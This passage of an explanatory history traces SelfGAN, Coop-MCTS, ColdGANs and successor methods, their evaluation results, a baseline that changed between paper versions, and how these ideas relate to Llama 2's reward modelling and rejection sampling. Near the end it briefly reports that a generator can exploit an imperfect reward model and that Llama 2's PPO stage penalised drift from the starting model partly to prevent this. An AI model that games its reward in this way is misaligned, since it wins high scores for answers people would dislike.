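| Teacher forcing | Coop-MCTS | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
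| SelfGAN | Beam search | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| SelfGAN | Coop-MCTS | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

With the plain generator, Coop-MCTS made summaries more relevant but less accurate. The same happened with a ColdGAN generator, where consistency fell from 3.8 to 3.4. Searching for text that sounds human can evidently favour good writing over accuracy.

SelfGAN, trained on Coop-MCTS texts, did not have this problem, which is surprising because its first training texts came from the search that lowered accuracy. Perhaps the discriminator, which sees the article, learned to detect invented facts during training. SelfGAN with beam search is the most useful result in practice, because it beats teacher forcing significantly on three of the four qualities and needs no discriminator after training.

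The team held out one discriminator from both training and search. It classified 15.3% of summaries from SelfGAN with Coop-MCTS as human, compared with 8.6% of those from teacher forcing with beam search. For questions, the share rose from 15.2% to 26.2%. The gain is clear, but the discriminator still classified about 85% of the SelfGAN summaries as machine-made.

The systems rank differently on ROUGE. The plain generator with best-of-N selection scored 44.1 on ROUGE-1, above the 43.5 of SelfGAN with Coop-MCTS, although the held-out discriminator accepted only 9% of its summaries. Readers didn't rate the best-of-N summaries, so they might have liked them nearly as much as those from Coop-MCTS, which takes much more compute. SelfGAN trained on best-of-N texts and then used with beam search scored 43.0, against 42.3 for teacher forcing.

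The team calls SelfGAN's results state of the art, but this is true at most for models of its size. Their own BART ColdGAN had already scored 23.05 BLEU-4 on question generation, compared with SelfGAN's best of 21.1. Training SelfGAN with Coop-MCTS on the news summaries took 26 hours on four data-centre GPUs, compared with 2 hours for teacher forcing, and the team names this training time as the main limitation.

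### A baseline that changed between versions

The baseline, a teacher-forced summariser, has a ROUGE-1 score of 36.8 in the June 2021 preprint of *To Beam Or Not To Beam* and 42.3 in the NeurIPS version. In the NeurIPS version, the text around the new table still has the old results, including a ROUGE-1 of 38.6 for SelfGAN with beam search, where the table has 42.8. Scialom's thesis reproduces both the new table and the old text.

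The higher baseline is probably right, since it matches the 42.34 the team reported for the same model in the ColdGANs experiments. It makes SelfGAN's advantage much smaller. With beam search for both models, the ROUGE-1 gain falls from 1.8 points in the preprint to 0.5 in the published table. The prose also lists the Coop-MCTS version of SelfGAN as the best on both tasks under beam search, but in the new table the version trained on DAS texts has higher ROUGE scores for summaries.

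A faulty baseline model would also have made the preprint's human ratings misleading, which seems unlikely. The discriminator percentages barely changed between versions, which suggests that the summaries stayed the same and the team only corrected how it computed word overlap.

### A perfect discriminator and unlimited search

With only one reference, teacher forcing penalises every other good wording. Scialom ends his thesis by arguing that SelfGAN offers a "theoretical solution" to this problem.

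A perfect discriminator would accept every summary that a person might acceptably write and reject all other texts, and an unlimited search would examine every possible text. Together they would find the acceptable summary to which the generator already gives the highest probability. Training on that summary would never push the generator away from a good text towards somebody else's wording, because if its most probable summary were already acceptable, that summary would be the target. Scialom therefore calls SelfGAN a generalisation of teacher forcing.

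The argument works only if the discriminator accepts a machine-written text whenever a person could have written it. But earlier in the thesis, Scialom describes a perfect discriminator as one that scores every human text 1 and every machine text 0, so a search guided by it would find no text to accept.

Unlimited training would not produce the discriminator he needs either. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, the best possible classifier learns

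$$D^*(X,Y) = \frac{p_{\text{human}}(Y\mid X)}{p_{\text{human}}(Y\mid X)+p_{\text{machine}}(Y\mid X)}$$

The discriminator gives a score of 0.5 to a summary that people and the machine write equally often, however good it is. If the machine starts to write that summary more often than people do, the score drops below 0.5. The summary the generator is most likely to produce is therefore also the most likely to get a low score, even if nothing is wrong with it.

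The search is also severely limited. For a 60-token summary, 50 simulations per token make 3,000 evaluations, while T5's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{270}$ sequences of that length. When Coop-MCTS searched with the plain generator, the discriminator guiding it classified only 20% of the resulting summaries as human. SelfGAN trains on the search's output whether or not the discriminator accepts it, so at the start the discriminator rejects about four in five of the training targets, which the argument would exclude.

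A longer search would not necessarily help, because it would also have more chances to find texts that the discriminator wrongly accepts. The discriminator's accuracy therefore matters more as the search improves. When Coop-MCTS replaced beam search on the plain generator, the guiding discriminator accepted 20% of texts, up from 9%, but the held-out discriminator accepted only 12%, up from 8%, and readers found more factual errors.

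## How the papers were received and what Llama 2 took from them

Few researchers cited the three papers. Scopus, which mainly counts citations from journals and conference proceedings, lists 10 for *ColdGANs*, 11 for *Discriminative Adversarial Search* and 19 for *To Beam Or Not To Beam*, according to undated figures in the University of Trento's repository. It lists 95 for *Answers Unite!*, the team's 2019 paper on question-answering metrics.

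Scialom told Latent Space in July 2024 that the papers had "like 10, 50 citations", and that they would have had many more if he had given the method a different name. He would now call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with the discriminator as a "synthetic human in the loop". RLHF trains a model on a reward learned from people's preferences between outputs, and by 2024 it was a standard way to make chatbots.

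The name is probably only part of the explanation. In 2020 a NeurIPS reviewer told Scialom and his colleagues that exposure bias seemed a weaker motive after the "stellar results" of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Those models wrote well even though OpenAI had trained them only to predict the next token of human text.

### Two successors

The most direct successor was Generative Cooperative Networks, which Lamprier and colleagues from the same group presented at ICML in 2022. It starts from an objection to methods like SelfGAN.

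If a generator already wrote exactly as people do, the best possible discriminator would give every text a score of 0.5. If the next training targets depended only on that score, all texts would be equally good targets, and training on them would undo what the generator had learned. Lamprier and colleagues conclude that "discrimination cannot be all you need." They concede that SelfGAN is less extreme, because its search considers only tokens that the generator finds probable.

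Their remedy is to multiply the discriminator's score by the generator's own probability. If $p_{t-1}$ is the generator after the previous round and $D_t$ the new discriminator, the next target is

$$q_t(Y) = \frac{p_{t-1}(Y)\,D_t(Y)}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_Y p_{t-1}(Y)\,D_t(Y)$$

Suppose an article has only two possible summaries, A and B, and people write A 80% of the time and B 20%. If a generator starts at 50% each, an ideal discriminator scores A at about 0.62 and B at about 0.29, so the next target for A is 68%. The target rises to 75% and then 78% in the following rounds, and settles at 80%, where both scores are 0.5. A target based on the discriminator alone would send a generator that had reached 80% back to 50%.

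Lamprier and colleagues prove that this process converges to the human distribution if both models are perfect learners. A second theorem asks less of the discriminator. Let $\eta$ be a number above ½ such that the average of $\log D_t$ on human texts and the average of $\log(1-D_t)$ on machine texts are both at least $\log\eta$. If the generator matches its target, its distance from the human distribution (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) changes in each round by

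$$\log Z_t - \mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[\log D_t] \;\le\; \log(1-\eta) - \log\eta \;<\; 0$$

The bound holds because $Z_t$ is the discriminator's average score for machine texts, and the condition on those texts keeps that average at or below $1-\eta$. With $\eta = 0.6$, the distance falls by at least 0.4 per round. In practice the generator only takes a few steps towards each target, so the theorem gives some reason for optimism but doesn't guarantee the decrease.

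In the simplest version, the update is almost the ordinary language GAN update divided by $Z_t$. As the generator improves, the average score rises and the steps shrink, which replaces the hand-tuned schedule that ColdGANs needed. On question generation with ordinary sampling, dividing by $Z_t$ prevented the collapse and raised BLEU from 9.4 to 16.5, but this only equaled the score of teacher forcing.

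The improvement came from better sampling. A nucleus mixture reached 17.5 and tree search 18.0, compared with 17.2 for SelfGAN. On summaries, the two versions scored almost the same, at 39.0 and 39.1 ROUGE-1, although tree search took 32 hours to train and the nucleus mixture took 8.

For teacher forcing and SelfGAN, Lamprier and colleagues list summary scores from the preprint of *To Beam Or Not To Beam*, although the NeurIPS version had replaced them with higher ones. The ranking may still be right if the group scored every model in the same way, but the size of the gains is uncertain.

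The other successor, *Which Discriminator for Cooperative Text Generation?* (Chaffin, Scialom and colleagues, 2022), addressed the slowness of searches that run a discriminator at every token. It compared three discriminator designs that differ in how much computation each new token requires.

- A bidirectional discriminator relates every token to every other, so it has to process the whole text again whenever the search adds a token. At 100 tokens, that means about 10,000 comparisons per attention layer.
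- A left-to-right discriminator relates each token only to earlier ones. It can reuse its previous work and needs about 100.
- A generative discriminator uses a language model conditioned on each class, and scores every possible next token at once.

The team used tree search to write positive or negative product reviews and news on a chosen topic, then checked the results with a separate classifier. The bidirectional design was the most accurate, and the left-to-right one came close. With twice as many search steps, the left-to-right design matched the bidirectional one and still used less computation. The generative design did about ten percentage points worse on reviews. It also saved no computation, because tree search explores a few continuations deeply and gains little from scoring the whole vocabulary.

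These discriminators detected sentiment and topic, so the study supports guided search for controlling text but provides little evidence about whether it makes text more like human writing.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), who were outside the group, used a design close to SelfGAN's in *Enhancing Text Generation with Cooperative Training*. They trained a generator and a discriminator together until their scores agreed, with the generator learning directly from selected samples. They too chose this design to avoid the instability of adversarial training.

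### Paying for human judgement

The introduction to ColdGANs discusses a 2019 OpenAI paper in which Ziegler and colleagues used human judgements to reward text generators. Scialom and colleagues wrote that this worked very well and came close to the best possible reward, but was "obviously not a viable solution in practice". They took its success as evidence that a good enough reward would produce excellent text.

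Scialom gave Latent Space much the same account four years later. He said OpenAI's work was the inspiration, but academics couldn't pay for that kind of annotation, so the question was "how to simulate it".

Human feedback was "not viable" on a doctoral student's budget, but companies could already afford it. OpenAI published summarisers trained on human comparisons at the same NeurIPS conference as ColdGANs. In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) count 176,625 comparisons in OpenAI's dataset. Meta collected 1,418,091 for Llama 2, its openly released family of language models. Scialom, the paper's last author and one of seven people it names as science and engineering leaders, recalls an annotation budget in the millions of dollars.

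For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and marked how much better the chosen one was. The team used these choices to train reward models, which give a response a score. Each began as a copy of the chat model, with a single number as its output in place of next-token probabilities. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, training minimises

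$$-\log \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\bigr)$$

Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The margin $m$ is larger when the annotator saw a large difference between the two responses. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the loss is about 0.13 with no margin and 0.31 with a margin of 1, so training with the margin pushes the scores further apart.

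This is logistic regression, as in a discriminator, but applied to the difference between two scores. The formula doesn't depend on who wrote the responses, so the reward model, unlike a discriminator, can learn from two machine-written ones.

Touvron's team trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the two goals can conflict. The helpfulness model's scores matched annotators' preferences in 63.2% of new helpfulness comparisons, and the safety model's scores matched them in 64.5% of new safety comparisons. When annotators had called one response "significantly better", these rates rose to 80.7% for helpfulness and 94.3% for safety.

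Those figures are lower than the 97% accuracy of some discriminators, but that accuracy had made language GANs harder to train. A reward model only has to rank one machine answer above another, so accuracy at spotting machine text is a bad guide to how useful a reward will be.

### What the Llama 2 paper cites

The clearest documented link is the need to keep retraining the reward model. As the chat model improved, its answers changed, and Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on answers unlike those it has trained on. They call this "hyper-specialization" and cite ColdGANs for it. They therefore collected new comparisons using the latest models before each round of training, with annotations arriving in weekly batches.

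The evidence in ColdGANs fits this use only loosely. Its main experiment varied the sampling temperature of one summariser, not its stage of training. ColdGANs also tested discriminators on samples from an earlier stage, but the problem in Llama 2 was the opposite, an old reward model scoring new samples. Touvron and colleagues make the claim without giving a figure for the drop in accuracy. Even so, Scialom told Latent Space that the Llama 2 team had to work out for itself how often to retrain its models, so his earlier finding may well have influenced the answer.

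The other citation appears to be a mistake. Llama 2's team sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the highest-reward answer and trained the model on it, a method known as rejection sampling fine-tuning. The Llama 2 paper describes the training step as "similar to Scialom et al. (2020a)", listed in its bibliography as Discriminative Adversarial Search. But that method does not update the generator's parameters, as Scialom and colleagues note in their abstract.

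SelfGAN is a much closer match because it does train on the texts it selects, but the bibliography omits *To Beam Or Not To Beam*, the paper that introduced it. ColdGANs would also have been a better reference, since it at least reinforces the samples its discriminator accepts. Scialom helped write all of these papers, so the most likely explanation is that someone cited the wrong one.

### Rejection sampling and SelfGAN

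SelfGAN's best-of-N version and Llama 2's rejection sampling follow nearly the same steps.

| Step | SelfGAN, best of N | Llama 2, rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Summariser trained on human references | Chat model trained on example answers |
| What the judge learns from | Human and machine texts | People's choices between two answers |
| Sampling | N texts from the current generator | K answers from the latest model |
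| Selection | Highest discriminator score | Highest reward-model score |
| Generator training | Teacher forcing on the selected text | The same |
| Updating the judge | Continually, on new machine texts | Between rounds, on new human choices |

Besides the judge, the main difference is how often the model is updated. SelfGAN updates its generator as it works through the articles, whereas Touvron and colleagues collected a whole dataset of selected answers before training on it, and repeated this over successive versions of the model. They sampled only from the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller ones on its answers. After the fourth version they added PPO, which generates one answer per prompt and updates the model as it goes.

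The resemblance does not prove that Llama 2's method came from SelfGAN. For selecting the best of several samples, Touvron's team credits a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues and earlier work by Deng and colleagues. SelfGAN borrowed its re-ranking method from the same work by Deng and colleagues, so the two projects may be alike partly because they share a source.

ColdGANs and Llama 2 also both reused old samples, but for different purposes. ColdGANs used them to keep the discriminator able to recognize old faults. The Llama 2 team used them to preserve the generator's skills. Up to the third version, the team had trained each model only on samples from the previous one, and the third became worse at writing rhymes. Adding the best samples from all earlier rounds fixed the problem. Touvron and colleagues credit the idea to two 2019 papers on reinforcement learning, one of them about the game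 *StarCraft II*.

Llama 2 favored higher temperatures than ColdGANs. With 10 to 100 samples per prompt, the highest rewards came at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3, whereas the coldest ColdGAN used 0.2. When only the best sample counts, bad ones waste only computing time. If one answer in twenty is excellent, a batch of 20 has a 64% chance of containing at least one, and more varied sampling can improve those odds. ColdGANs did not select among samples in this way, so a strange text could waste or distort an update.

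Llama 2's annotators compared answers from different models at varying temperatures, so the reward models had seen a wide range of text. This may have reduced the mismatch that ColdGANs warned about, which higher temperatures could otherwise cause. The team varied the models and temperatures to make the data more diverse, and did not connect this choice with ColdGANs.

### Rewarding better text than people write

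A discriminator rewards text for resembling what people write. Even an ideal discriminator would give a brilliant summary a low score if people almost never write summaries like it, so a model trained this way can at most learn to write as people do.

Preferences don't have this limit, because people can recognise better writing than they can produce. Scialom gave the example on Latent Space that he is terrible at writing haiku but can easily tell which of two he prefers.

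He came to this view during the project. At first he wanted to spend heavily on human-written answers, and planned to collect some preferences because "everyone is doing it". Within a few weeks, he says, the model's answers were better than the annotators' most of the time. He suspected that the annotators were bad, but after checking he decided that the model really was good.

The published account reports more modestly that Touvron and colleagues examined 180 examples by hand and found the model's answers "often competitive" with the human ones. They stopped collecting written answers at 27,540 and shifted their effort to comparisons.

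According to the Llama 2 paper, annotators' answers vary in quality, and a model trained on them learns to imitate the careless ones too. Comparisons teach the reward model to give those answers low scores, and successive versions of Llama 2-Chat produced fewer of them. Training on written answers also limits the model to what the best annotators can write.

Models trained by imitation can still exceed the human average, however. In the ColdGANs experiments, even the teacher-forced BART scored higher than people on fluency, which Scialom and colleagues attributed to people's more informal language. A model that favours the most typical wording can write more fluently than the average person because it avoids individual slips. It has no comparable way to find an answer that people would prefer but seldom write.

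A reward model trained on human preferences is still an imperfect judge that the generator can learn to exploit. During PPO, Touvron and colleagues penalised the model for moving too far from its starting point, partly to prevent high rewards for answers that people would dislike. Llama 2-Chat's advantage over ChatGPT was also larger when judged by their own reward models than when judged by GPT-4. ColdGANs had shown a similar gap between the discriminator used in training and a new one. Human raters found the 70-billion-parameter model about as helpful as ChatGPT, with 36% wins and 31.5% ties.

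For Llama 3, Meta relied even less on human writing. Scialom told Latent Space that the model's post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, began with answers generated by Llama 2 and used almost none written by people. He reasoned that new human answers would have been worse than Llama 2's. The team also used Llama 2 to sort web pages by quality and topic when selecting text for the main training.

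In some cases, people still had to do more than choose between answers. If both answers to a coding question are wrong, for example, preferring one doesn't show the model how to get it right. Scialom describes a method called "teacher critic", in which the annotator picks the better answer and then corrects it, which gives the model both a preference and a human-edited example to imitate.
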